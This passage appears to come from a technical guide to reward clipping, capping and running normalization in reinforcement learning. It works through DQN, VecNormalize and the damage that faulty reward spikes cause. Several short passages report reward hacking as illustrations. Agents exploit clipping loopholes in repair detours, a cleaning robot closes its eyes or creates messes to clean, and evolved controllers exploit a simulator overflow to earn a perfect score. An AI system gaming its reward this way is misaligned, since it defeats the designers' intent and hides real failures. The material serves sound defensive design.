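Code that runs after the reward function can also push a bounded reward out of its range. When an episode runs out of time, Rudin and colleagues add the value network's prediction of all later rewards to the episode's final reward, so that training does not treat the time limit as a failure. The prediction is a sum over many steps and can be far larger than any single reward. If it is wrong, the error enters training through the reward, even though the reward formula itself is bounded. The bound on the return, R/(1 − γ), is a natural limit for the added prediction.

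Clipping individual steps can let an agent gain reward without making progress. Some designers reward an agent for each change in a progress score, so a detour that returns to its starting point earns zero in total. Suppose a mistake lowers the score by 0.6 and two repair steps raise it by 0.3 each. If clipping limits the loss in any one step to 0.3, the detour earns −0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.3, and the agent can repeat it.

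*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a cycle of this kind in its own reward and checked whether training exploited it. Such cycles occurred in 1.2% to 1.5% of 57,600 attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulation, and on average the clip removed slightly more reward than it added. The model therefore did not learn to exploit the loophole regularly, at least in three fairly short runs with a small language model. A variant that rewarded progress and ignored losses did worse. Between the first and second halves of training, its rewarded steps per episode doubled from 8.6 to 17.3 while its success rate fell from 17% to 14%. The team also implemented a possible repair, which carries the clipped part of a loss forward and subtracts it in later steps, but did not use it in the reported runs.

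Limiting the total penalty per episode can keep successful episodes ranked above failed ones. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) trains a model that controls a robot by calling software tools, and penalizes it for stalling after a failed check. The penalty can never exceed half of the reward for success, so every successful episode ranks above every failed one. A separate penalty subtracts 0.05 for each invalid tool call, up to 0.5 per episode. This limit also has a drawback, because the eleventh invalid call and all later ones add no further penalty.

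*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also raises the choice between steps and episodes. It lists reward capping among possible remedies for reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways the designer did not intend. It argues that a simple cap may be enough in some cases because it defeats strategies with a low chance of an extreme reward. Suppose an agent can try to exploit a fault that gives a reward of 1,000,000 once in 10,000 attempts and nothing otherwise. The average reward per attempt is 100, far above the 1.25 that the best intended behavior earns. With a cap of 2, the average falls to 0.0002, so the agent has no reason to try it.

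The paper states two limits of capping. If a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no dirt, a cap cannot stop it from closing its eyes, because that strategy earns an ordinary reward every time. Designers may also have to cap the total reward instead of the reward per step. In another of the paper's examples, a robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans may make new messes to clean up. Each reward is normal in size, so a cap per step changes nothing, while a cap on the total limits what the robot can gain.

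Once the agent reaches a cap on total reward, further work earns it nothing. The same action in the same situation may also earn 1 or 0 depending on how much reward the agent has already collected, so the value network needs the running total as an input to predict rewards correctly.

### A perfect score from an overflow

All of these bounds act on the reward or its terms, and a fault further upstream can defeat them, as Feldt's aircraft brake shows. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a system in which an incoming aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a program sets the brake pressure on the drums once for every 10 meters of cable. Feldt bred these programs by testing a population of them in a simulator and recombining and mutating the best.

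The aircraft had to stop within 335 meters. The force on the cable could not exceed 360 kilonewtons, the deceleration could not exceed 2.8 g, and the pull on the hook had to stay within the aircraft's structural limits. A program received penalty points for each of these four criteria, up to a fixed maximum per criterion. A perfect program scored 0, and no program could score more than the sum of the four maximums.

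*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which sets the story on an aircraft carrier, reports that the near-perfect programs that made Feldt suspicious could apparently stop even heavy bombers. Feldt found no error in the evolutionary algorithm and turned to the simulator. The overflow was in the calculation of the force when the hook catches the cable. An enormous force rolled over to zero, so the simulation showed no strain on the cable, the hook or the pilot, and a program that would have torn the aircraft apart received the perfect score of 0.

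Neither a bound on the output nor a check for finite values would catch this score, because 0 is finite and is the best legal value. The fault was visible in the intermediate results. The most energetic landing in Feldt's specification carries 88.1 million joules. Stopping the aircraft within 335 meters takes an average force of about 263 kilonewtons, ignoring drag and friction, so a simulated peak force of zero is inconsistent with a stopped aircraft. A test that compares the force with the energy would have rejected the landing, just as a minimum time rejects the 10 ns reading.

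Feldt's 1998 paper does not mention the overflow, but it warns that the evaluation environment must be free of errors because it is "a single point of failure" for every program it judges. The warning also applies to conclusions people draw from the results. In Feldt (1999), *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, none of 400 evolved controllers exceeded the limit on cable force, and Feldt suggested that a weaker and possibly cheaper cable might do. Whether that is safe depends on the simulator computing the force correctly, and a score within its range does not prove that it did.

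## Clipping every reward to a fixed interval

Engineers cannot always rewrite the reward formula. The reward may be the score of a commercial video game, or come from a program that somebody else maintains. A clip works on the finished number instead. With a limit c, it replaces the raw reward r by

clip(r) = max(−c, min(c, r)),

so a reward of 1,000,000 has the same effect on training as a reward of c. Once the check for non-finite values has run, this holds whatever caused the spike. The drawback is that a clip treats a large honest reward exactly like a faulty one.

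### The DQN procedure

Clipping became standard through DQN (deep Q-network), a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari 2600 games from screen images. For each action a in a situation s, its network estimates the discounted reward that the agent will collect from then on, written Q(s, a). The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The raw reward is the change in the game's score, and after each step training moves Q(s, a) toward the target

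Y = clip(r) + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the actions available there.

Van Hasselt and colleagues describe two limits in the 2015 version of DQN. One clips the reward to [−1, 1] before it enters the target. The other clips the error, Y − Q(s, a), to the same interval before it changes the weights, which has the same effect as a Huber loss with a threshold of 1. The error clip alone would still let a recurring spike of a million pull the prediction toward that value. Adding the reward clip means each spike adds only 1 to the target.

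The error clip is easy to program incorrectly. The limit has to apply to the gradient. If the code instead clips the error, squares it and uses automatic differentiation, the gradient is zero for every error beyond the limit, and the network learns nothing from the samples it predicts worst.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced reward clipping so that they could use one learning rate for seven games with very different scores. They clipped rewards only during training and evaluated the agent on the real score. They warned that clipping could hurt performance because the agent can't tell large rewards from small ones. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, list maximum scores for the full set of 57 Atari games, ranging from 10 in Surround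 to 89 million in Video Pinball.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that some earlier Atari agents divided every reward by the size of the first nonzero reward they received. Dividing by a constant preserves the ratios between rewards, so it doesn't change which policy is best. But it doesn't protect against faulty rewards. A later spike stays just as large relative to the other rewards, and if the first nonzero reward is itself a spike of 1,000,000, the agent divides every correct reward by a million for the rest of training.

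### Clipping and keeping only the sign

Descriptions of DQN's rule disagree. The 2013 paper sets every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the 2015 version in the same way. This keeps only the sign of the reward. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) instead describes a clip to [−1, 1]. On Atari the two rules give identical results, because scores change by whole numbers. In tasks with fractional rewards they do not:

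| Raw reward | Clipped to [−1, 1] | Sign only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| −0.001 | −0.001 | −1 |
| 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 in 64-bit arithmetic | 0.00000000000000006 | 1 |

The last row shows a rounding error. The exact answer is 0, but the computer's result is slightly positive, and the sign rule turns it into a full reward. If a robot earns reward for each change in its distance to a goal, this kind of error could give it the maximum reward for standing still. The sign rule therefore removes spikes but can amplify rounding errors. It is also useless for the speed reward, which is positive for any program that runs.

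### The bound on the return

The bound on the return for limited rewards follows from adding up the largest rewards that the clip allows:

S = c + γc + γ²c + γ³c + …

The terms after the first add up to γ times the whole sum S, so S = c + γS, which gives S = c/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 100, which the agent reaches only by earning the maximum reward at every step forever. Clipping cuts a spike of 1,000,000 to 1, so the amount it adds to the return counted from a hundred steps earlier falls from about 366,000 to about 0.37.

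The bound applies to true returns, but a network's predictions can still exceed it. Clipping limits only the reward term in the target Y. The other term is the network's own estimate, and an error there feeds into further targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) measured how often this happens by training 336 variants of DQN on each of 57 Atari games, three times each, with rewards clipped to [−1, 1] and γ = 0.99. When the targets came from the same network that training was updating, 61% of runs produced estimates beyond the bound of 100. Estimates often exceeded a million and then usually fell back below 100, and none became NaN. Variants that computed their targets with an older copy of the network were the most stable.

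If the reward clip is working, such an impossible prediction comes from the learning process, and a tighter clip is unlikely to fix it.

### Frequency in place of sum

If every nonzero reward has a magnitude of at least c, as in most Atari games with c = 1, clipping to [−c, c] turns each reward into c, 0 or −c. The return is then c times the difference between the number of gains and the number of losses, with later ones discounted. The agent therefore maximizes this difference, regardless of how large each gain or loss was before clipping.

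In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100 (*Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019), and a ghost can be worth 1,600. After clipping, each is worth 1. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) points out that if the reward in Bowling is the number of pins that fall, any policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal under the clipped reward, because a strike earns no more than a single pin.

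Clipping causes no such distortion when all nonzero rewards have the same size. Pong's rewards are already 1 and −1, so clipping at 1 leaves them unchanged. In a game where every reward is 0 or 100, clipping at 1 is the same as dividing by 100.

### Two reversals

Clipping can reverse the ranking of two strategies, so that training favors the worse one. The table gives the average reward per step for two pairs of strategies, with a clip to [−1, 1].

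| Strategy | Raw average | Clipped average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points every 10 steps | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 point every 2 steps | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | | |
| +1 per step, but −1,000 instead with a 1% chance | −9.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 at every step | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first pair, the strategy with large rewards actually earns twice as much, but clipping reduces each reward of 10 to 1 and leaves the small rewards unchanged. The strategy with small rewards then appears to earn five times as much. Machado and colleagues observe that agents can get stuck collecting small rewards in a loop and ignore the main goal of a game, even when they are trained to maximize the real score. Clipping makes such loops more attractive because a small reward counts as much as a large one.

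The second pair is more dangerous. The risky strategy averages 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01 per step. After clipping, it averages 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.98, almost twice the safe strategy's 0.5. The clipped penalty for a disaster cancels the reward from only one ordinary step, so the agent learns to accept a disaster every hundred steps.

A lower limit of −L restores the correct order only if 0.99 − 0.01·L is less than 0.5, which requires L to be more than 49. In general, if a strategy earns g per step and with probability p suffers a disaster instead, while a safe alternative earns s, the lower limit has to satisfy

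L > ((1 − p)·g − s) / p.

The rarer the disaster, the further below zero the limit has to be. If the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and a true loss of 1,000,000, L would have to exceed 4,999.

Clipping does harm here if the −1,000 represents a real event, such as a robot falling down the stairs, because it hides how bad the event was. But if the −1,000 comes from a simulator glitch that affects both strategies equally often, the clipped averages are closer to the truth than the raw ones. We can't tell which is the case from the number alone.

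### Fifty-seven Atari games with and without the clip

In their 2016 paper, van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, with and without reward clipping. The unclipped version used PopArt, which rescales the learning targets. After 200 million frames per game, they averaged the best agent's score in each game over 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes.

Without clipping, the agent did at least as well on 32 of the 57 games. Measured on a scale set by human and random play, the median difference was +0.4% and the mean difference +34%. The overall tie conceals very large changes in both directions:

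| Game | Random play | Human | With clipping | Without clipping, with PopArt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the unclipped agent learned to hunt ghosts. The improvement in Bowling also fits the argument that clipping removes the difference in reward between a strike and a single pin.

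In Time Pilot, by contrast, the clipped agent scored more over a full game than the agent with raw rewards. The agent with raw rewards learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was a safer and more uniform way to play. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute the result to the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and one decision every four frames, a reward 12 seconds away counts for only 16% of its value, so the agent with raw rewards pursued large rewards without much regard for what followed. Clipping and discounting both distorted the objective, and in this game the two distortions partly cancelled.

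Star Gunner looks like a different problem. Without clipping, the agent scored below random play, which suggests that it failed to learn rather than learned a different strategy. In Video Pinball, which may be a milder case, the player can build up a multiplier that makes every later hit worth more. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, argue that when rewards grow during a game, errors from the high-scoring phase dominate training and the agent gets worse at the early phase it must survive to get there. Clipping prevents this by making early and late hits worth the same.

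The second agent in the 2016 comparison dropped both of DQN's clips and added PopArt, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the reward clip. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) came closer. Its experiments used a different type of agent, which learns a policy and a value network together, and trained three versions on the 57 games: one with clipped rewards, one with PopArt, and one with raw rewards and no rescaling. Each version ran with eight random seeds per game.

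Raw rewards did very poorly, even though the agent used RMSprop and a limit on the size of its gradients. Clipping did best overall, clearly ahead of PopArt. PopArt did better on several games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck in a poor policy. If clipping helped only by putting rewards on a common scale, PopArt should have matched it. Hessel and colleagues conclude that counting rewards is itself a good strategy for many Atari games, and suggest that clipping may also affect how the agent explores and how much risk it takes.

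That is an advantage of Atari's scoring systems, and there is little reason to expect it elsewhere. The team also moved two agents to 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite without retuning them. An agent with adaptive components, including PopArt, did much better than one with the usual Atari settings, including the clip. This is weaker evidence against clipping than it seems, because the suite's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a clip to [−1, 1] never changes them. The difference must come from the other components, or from PopArt's rescaling of small returns.

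### What newer agents do

Many of the strongest Atari agents after DQN stopped clipping rewards. *Observe and Look Further* trains on raw rewards and compresses the value estimates with a function that grows roughly like a square root. Dann and Thangarajah report that this compression became the dominant way to learn from unclipped Atari rewards, and that large agents such as Agent57 adopted it.

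Researchers still often clip rewards when training ordinary research agents. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 but reports the raw game scores. Sullivan and colleagues tested whether other techniques could replace reward clipping in PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They added several stabilizing techniques from another agent, DreamerV3. These recovered most of the performance that PPO lost without reward clipping, but plain PPO with reward clipping still performed slightly better.

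Other agents treat gains and losses differently. *IMPALA* (2018), a system for training on many machines in parallel, clips rewards to [−1, 1] when it learns a single task. For a set of 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world, it uses the formula

0.3 · min(tanh r, 0) + 5 · max(tanh r, 0).

A gain of 1 becomes 3.81 and a loss of 1 becomes −0.23. Very large gains approach 5 and very large losses approach −0.3, so with γ = 0.99 returns lie between −30 and 500. The paper calls this "optimistic asymmetric clipping". It keeps penalties from discouraging early exploration. But it has the same loophole as clipping the changes in a progress score, because an agent that gains a point and then loses it still collects 3.58.

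### Choosing the limit

DQN's limit of 1 both cuts off extreme values and brings rewards to a size that suits the learning rate. Designers can separate these two effects by clipping at a limit c that suits the task and then dividing by c. The network still receives rewards between −1 and 1, and honest strategies keep their order. The following procedure starts from the largest honest reward.

1. Work out the largest reward that honest behavior can earn in one step. Like the minimum runtime, this figure has to come from the task and not from a log, where the largest value may be a fault. For the speed reward with a 2 ms minimum, it is 5.

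2. Settle what counts as one reward. Atari agents usually repeat each action for several frames. If the code adds up the points from four frames and then clips at 1, four one-point hits earn 1. If it clips each frame first, they earn 4.

3. Leave room for measurement noise. Suppose one program measures 1.0 or 1.5 with equal odds, for an average of 1.25, and another always measures 1.2. A clip at 1.25 lowers the first average to 1.125 and reverses their order.

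4. Set the lower limit separately, from the largest honest loss. If that loss is rare and severe, the inequality for L shows how far down the limit must be to deter it.

5. Compare several known strategies under the raw and the clipped reward before training. Recorded episodes from weak and strong agents will do, together with a few scripted ones that include a disaster. If the order changes although all the rewards are honest, the limit is too tight.

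If the measurement code already rejects times below 2 ms, the clip at 5 should never change a reward. The clip is then a backup, and even one clipped reward means that the timing check failed.

Limits often have to be asymmetric because genuine gains and losses have different ranges. The speed reward, for example, has no genuine negative values. Training also reinforces behavior that causes positive spikes, so a loose upper limit can lead the agent to exploit them. Because training discourages behavior that causes negative spikes, a loose lower limit mainly exposes the network to large errors. This favors a tight upper limit and a lower limit that covers every genuine loss. Dividing the clipped rewards by the limit with the larger absolute value keeps the network's inputs within [−1, 1].

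Sometimes every limit works poorly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the upper limit would have to be 1,600 to preserve the value of ghosts. Dividing rewards by 1,600 makes a dot worth 0.006, and an agent tuned for rewards of 1 would learn very slowly from the dots it meets first. A limit of 1 avoids this problem but gives dots and ghosts the same reward. If genuine rewards span such a wide range, compressing the learning targets is a better option than clipping.

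When valid rewards have a narrow range, the exact clipping limit may hardly matter. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems, using a reward that a second model had learned from expert solutions. It tested five clipping intervals, from (0, 2) to (−10, 10), against a version without clipping. Across these settings, the model solved between 52% and 58% of new problems at the first attempt, with no trend as the interval widened, and the unclipped version tied for the best result. The experiment measured the effect of clipping in normal operation. It did not introduce faulty rewards, so it doesn't show how well clipping protects against them.

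### Signs that the limit is too low

The obvious metric to monitor is the clip rate, the share of raw rewards that clipping changes, measured separately for the upper and lower limits. A rate that climbs steadily as the agent improves suggests that legitimate rewards are reaching the limit. The size of the clipped rewards before clipping helps confirm this, because legitimate ones tend to lie just beyond the limit, such as 1.3 for a limit of 1.25, while spikes are often thousands of times larger.

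Behavior gives further clues. The clipped reward may keep rising while the raw score stalls or falls, which is why the log should include both. The agent may ignore the events a person would consider most valuable, such as the ghosts. Many answers may also tie at the maximum. If the speed reward is capped at 1, for example, even a program that copies the reference earns the top score.

A low clip rate does not prove that the limit is safe. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* recomputed rewards for stored attempts at online shopping, household and mathematics tasks, and found that its clip changed between 0.4% and 5.2% of them. The clipped rewards correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with those from an unclipped variant, which also differed in one other rule. The paper still does not claim that the clipped and unclipped rewards favor the same policies.

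The risky strategy with the 1% chance of −1,000 shows why such caution is right. Clipping changes only 1% of its rewards, and the raw and clipped rewards are perfectly correlated because the raw reward takes only two values. Yet clipping raises the average from −9.01 to 0.98, which ranks the worse strategy above the better one. Designers therefore have to compare the average raw and clipped rewards of whole strategies, over enough steps for the rare disasters to occur.

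## Dividing rewards by a running estimate of their spread

A fixed clip works only if someone knows the range of legitimate rewards in advance. Running normalization instead divides rewards by an estimate of their spread that is updated during training, so the network receives rewards of similar size whether a task's raw rewards are around 0.01 or 10,000. But a single spike that enters the estimate changes the scaling of every later reward.

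### The procedure in VecNormalize

VecNormalize is a wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 that normalizes observations and rewards. It handles each raw reward r as follows:

1. Update a running discounted return, U ← γ·U + r.
2. Add the new U to a mean μ and a variance σ² that cover every value of U since training began.
3. Divide the reward by the standard deviation, r / √(σ² + 10⁻⁸).
4. Clip the result to the range from −10 to 10.
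5. If the episode has ended, set U to 0.

The limits of ±10, the constant 10⁻⁸ and γ = 0.99 are the defaults. When a new value x arrives after n earlier ones, the usual update of the statistics is

μ′ = μ + (x − μ)/(n + 1)

σ²′ = [n·σ² + (x − μ)²·n/(n + 1)] / (n + 1).

Every past value has the same weight, so each new value changes the estimate less as training goes on. Parallel environments each have their own U but share one variance.

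The first few rewards come out too large. A common implementation starts with a variance of 1 but weights it as only 0.0001 of a sample. In a single environment, the division turns a first reward of 1 into 71, which the clip reduces to 10. The wrapper in lagom, a smaller library, avoids this by leaving the first reward unchanged.

Gymnasium, a library that provides standard training environments, has a similar wrapper called NormalizeReward. The differences matter for spikes:

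| | VecNormalize | NormalizeReward |
|---|---|---|
| Clip after the division | ±10 | None |
| Running return when an episode ends | Set to 0 | Keeps the final reward, drops the earlier ones |
| Running return at a time limit | Set to 0 | Keeps everything |
| Setting that freezes the statistics | `training=False` | `update_running_mean=False` |

A spike on the last step of an episode therefore stays in Gymnasium's running return during the next episode, while VecNormalize removes it.

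### Why the spread of returns

Both wrappers scale the returns, because the value network has to predict them, so the rewards themselves don't end up with a standard deviation of 1. In Gymnasium's example, a car that drives at random collects rewards with a variance of 0.0009 before normalization and 0.01 after.

In a 2018 exchange about OpenAI's Baselines library, reposted as Lightrun's *Gamma in VecNormalize for rms updates*, a user asked why the code didn't use the rewards instead of the returns. The commenter unixpickle replied with two examples. Rewards of 100, −101, 102 and −99 are large but nearly cancel, so the returns are small. Modest rewards of 10 at every step add up to returns of about 1,000 at γ = 0.99. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) adds that a constant offset leaves the variance of the rewards unchanged but can greatly change the size of the returns, and that sparse and dense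 rewards with the same maximum need different scales.

The true return sums discounted future rewards, whereas U sums past ones. A comment in Gymnasium's code says that using the discounted sum "makes no sense" and that it remains for backward compatibility. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) offers a justification for using U. It assumes that episodes have a fixed length T, that the average reward is the same at every step, and that the covariance of two rewards depends only on how many steps apart they are. The return from step t then covers T − t + 1 rewards, and U at step t covers t rewards. Over a whole episode, both cover every length from 1 to T, so their variances are equal when taken over all steps together, though they usually differ at any single step.

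Even so, a standard deviation of 1 doesn't keep the returns small, and the targets grow as the agent gets better and steadier. Suppose an agent earns 10 at every step of a 1,000-step episode. U climbs toward 1,000 and then stays there, which gives a standard deviation of about 199, so a return of 1,000 becomes 5. If the episodes last 10,000 steps, U is near 1,000 for almost the whole episode, the standard deviation falls to about 69, and the same return becomes 14.

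Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a value network that can only represent returns up to a fixed maximum. They divide rewards by either the standard deviation or the ratio of the largest running return so far to that maximum, whichever is greater.

### What subtracting the mean would change

Neither wrapper subtracts the mean, although normalizing data usually includes that step. Subtracting a mean m from every reward takes m·T from the total of an episode with T steps, which changes how short and long episodes compare.

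An agent might have one strategy that earns 5 points in a 10-step episode and another that earns 20 points in a 100-step episode. If it plays each equally often, the average reward is 25/110, or about 0.23 per step. Subtracting this average from every reward makes the short episode worth 2.7 and the long one −2.7, although the long one earned four times as much. Penalties produce the opposite error. If a robot in a maze loses 1 point per step until it finds the exit, the mean is −1, so every step is worth 0 after subtraction and the robot has no reason to leave.

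williamFalcon (2017), in *DeepRLHacks*, a set of notes on a talk by the PPO researcher John Schulman, records the rule as scaling rewards without shifting them, because a shift affects the agent's "will to live". The rule has exceptions. In a task that never ends, subtracting m lowers every return by the same m/(1 − γ), so no ranking changes. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) accordingly limits such shifts to tasks of that kind and notes that they change the problem in episodic ones. A shift is also harmless when all episodes have the same length.

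The speed reward is such a case if each program is a one-step episode, and the trouble comes from not subtracting the mean. Honest rewards spread evenly between 1 and 1.25 have a standard deviation of only 0.072. Dividing by it gives values between 13.9 and 17.3, which VecNormalize's default clip reduces to 10, so every honest program earns the same reward. Failures can prevent this at first. If a tenth of the programs fail and earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.34 and the honest rewards scale to between 2.9 and 3.6. As the agent stops failing, the standard deviation shrinks and the scaled rewards rise toward the clip.

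### How much scaling helps

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) multiplied rewards by constant factors in DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, and found large effects that were inconsistent across tasks and scaling factors.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied the scheme VecNormalize uses in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. They listed nine details in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, including reward scaling and a clip on the scaled rewards. They trained simulated walking robots with all 16 on/off combinations of four of these details, tuning the learning rate for each combination. The best scores required reward scaling, a particular initialization and a falling learning rate.

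The paper's published averages are for all the details together. With them, PPO scored 3,292 instead of 2,735 on the Walker2d task, 2,513 instead of 2,142 on Hopper, and 806 instead of 674 on Humanoid. These are gains of 17% to 20%, but the paper doesn't report how much of them is due to scaling. It is also unclear whether the scaling has to use the spread of returns. For a PPO variant without the usual limit on policy changes, the best settings found in the paper's search used the spread of single rewards on two of the three tasks.

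Lee and colleagues did isolate reward scaling, in an agent built on the soft actor-critic algorithm. They ran it on 57 control tasks, with three random seeds for each variant they compared with the full agent:

| Tasks | With reward scaling | Without |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (5) | 1.617 | 1.395 |
| HumanoidBench (14) | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Control Suite, hard (7) | 0.729 | 0.712 |
| Control Suite, easy (21) | 0.874 | 0.852 |
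| MyoSuite (10) | 0.847 | 0.840 |
| All 57 | 0.892 | 0.852 |

The loss is 14% on the MuJoCo tasks, whose returns vary most, and small elsewhere. The Control Suite's rewards are bounded, so they need little scaling. The confidence intervals for the overall scores overlap. Removing only the safeguard based on the largest return lowered the overall score to 0.868, mostly because of lower scores on the easy Control Suite tasks, where consistently high returns reduced the variance.

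Other results also depend on the task. Elsayed and colleagues trained agents that learn from each step once, without storing it. Without reward scaling, their agent did far worse on the Atari game Frostbite but about as well on Enduro. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Route Optimization in Post-Disaster Road Assessment* (2025) compared four treatments of the reward. Subtracting an exponential average of the mean and dividing by the matching standard deviation did best, and raw rewards did worst.

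Normalization can also hurt. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains agents to gain influence over their own future, or "empowerment". Normalizing rewards throughout training made little difference in continuous control but significantly lowered the empowerment learned in Craftax-Classic, a survival game. Sullivan and colleagues describe one way this can happen. When rewards are sparse, their standard deviation is small, so dividing by it amplifies noise. For example, if one-step episodes so far have produced only rounding errors of about 0.0001, VecNormalize scales them up to about 0.7.

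These experiments measured learning with correct rewards. They are a good reason to scale rewards in tasks where returns vary widely, but they don't test scaling as a defense against faults.

### One spike of 1,000,000

Suppose a single environment has run for a million steps, and its running return has had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A fault then produces a reward of 1,000,000, and the episode continues.

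On that step the variance rises from 1 to about (10⁶)²/10⁶ = 1,000,000, so the standard deviation is 1,000 and the division turns the spike into 1,000. VecNormalize then clips it to 10, while Gymnasium's wrapper has no clip and passes on 1,000. The size of the spike hardly matters, because a much larger value X raises the standard deviation to about X/√n, so the division always gives a result near √n.

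The damage continues because the spike stays in the running return. On the following steps, U is about 990,000, then 980,100, and so on, and it takes nearly 1,400 steps to fall below 1. Each of these values enters the variance. Their squares add up to

10¹² · (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 10¹²/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 5 × 10¹³.

Dividing this by a million samples gives a variance of about 5 × 10⁷ and a standard deviation of about 7,100. Nearly all the increase happens within 230 steps. If the episode had ended with the spike, VecNormalize would have cleared U and the standard deviation would have stayed near 1,000.

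An ordinary reward of 1 now reaches the agent as 0.00014. The value network was trained on returns about 7,100 times as large, so until it adapts, the advantages consist almost entirely of its errors. PPO usually rescales advantages within each batch, which restores the size of the policy updates but amplifies those errors. Without that rescaling, any loss term with a fixed weight, such as a bonus for random behavior, dominates.

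Recovery is very slow because a cumulative average never discards the spike, only dilutes it. Halving the standard deviation takes three million more steps. After 100 million steps in total it is still about 700. To bring it down to 2, the variance has to fall to 4, which requires

5 × 10¹³ / n + 1 = 4, so n ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ steps.

At 10,000 steps per second, that is 53 years.

The clip can't prevent any of this, because it acts after the raw reward has entered the statistics. The spike also loosens the clip. Clipping normalized rewards at 10 means clipping raw rewards at 10 standard deviations, and the spike raises that raw limit from 10 to about 71,000. A second faulty reward of 50,000 would then be normalized to 7 and pass unclipped, while ordinary rewards would be normalized to 0.00014.

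A spike early in training may not reach the clip, because √n is below 10 for roughly the first hundred steps. The clip rate then stays at zero even though the spike sets the scale for the rest of the run.

Subtracting the mean would make the problem worse. The lingering values of U add up to 10⁸, which raises the mean of the running return by 100. A wrapper that subtracted this mean would turn a reward of 1 into (1 − 100)/7,100, or −0.014. Every step would then carry a penalty, so the agent would gain by ending the episode.

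### Infinity and overflow in the statistics

An infinite reward permanently corrupts the running variance because the variance calculation subtracts a mean from the new value. Both are infinite, and infinity minus infinity is NaN. From that step on, every reward divided by the standard deviation is NaN, and clipping leaves it unchanged. Ending the episode resets U but not the variance. Since parallel environments share the variance, an infinite reward in one of them turns the rewards in all of them into NaN.

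Large finite rewards can cause a failure that is harder to notice. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so squaring anything above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ overflows to infinity. Code that multiplies the square by the number of samples before dividing overflows sooner, at about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ after a million samples. The variance is then infinite but the mean is still finite, so normalization turns every ordinary reward into exactly 0 for the rest of the run. A check for non-finite rewards won't catch this, because the rewards are finite both before and after normalization, so the code should test the variance too.

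ProtoMotions, a library for training simulated characters, stores its running mean and variance as 64-bit numbers, which raises the limit to about 10¹⁵⁴. NumPy's `nan_to_num` replaces infinity with a finite number so large that its square still overflows.

### Keeping the statistics clean

The table applies several remedies to the spike of 1,000,000. The last row assumes a value network that can represent returns up to 5.

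| What the code divides by | Highest value after the spike | Further steps until it is back to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative deviation, raw rewards | 7,100 | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| Cumulative deviation, rewards first clipped at ±10 | 1.0025 | None needed |
| Exponential average with decay 0.99999, raw rewards | About 22,000 | 1.9 million |
| Fixed constant of 1 | 1 | None needed |
| Lee and colleagues' rule, raw rewards | 200,000 | Never |

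**Clipping or rejecting reward spikes before normalization** is the simplest remedy and works best. In Stable-Baselines3, the wrapper that checks and clips raw rewards has to sit beneath VecNormalize. Lowering VecNormalize's own `clip_reward` doesn't help, and neither does ProtoMotions' optional clamp, because both act on the normalized output. Tianshou, another training library, excludes infinity and NaN from the moving average in its `statistics` module, but a reward of 1,000,000 still gets in.

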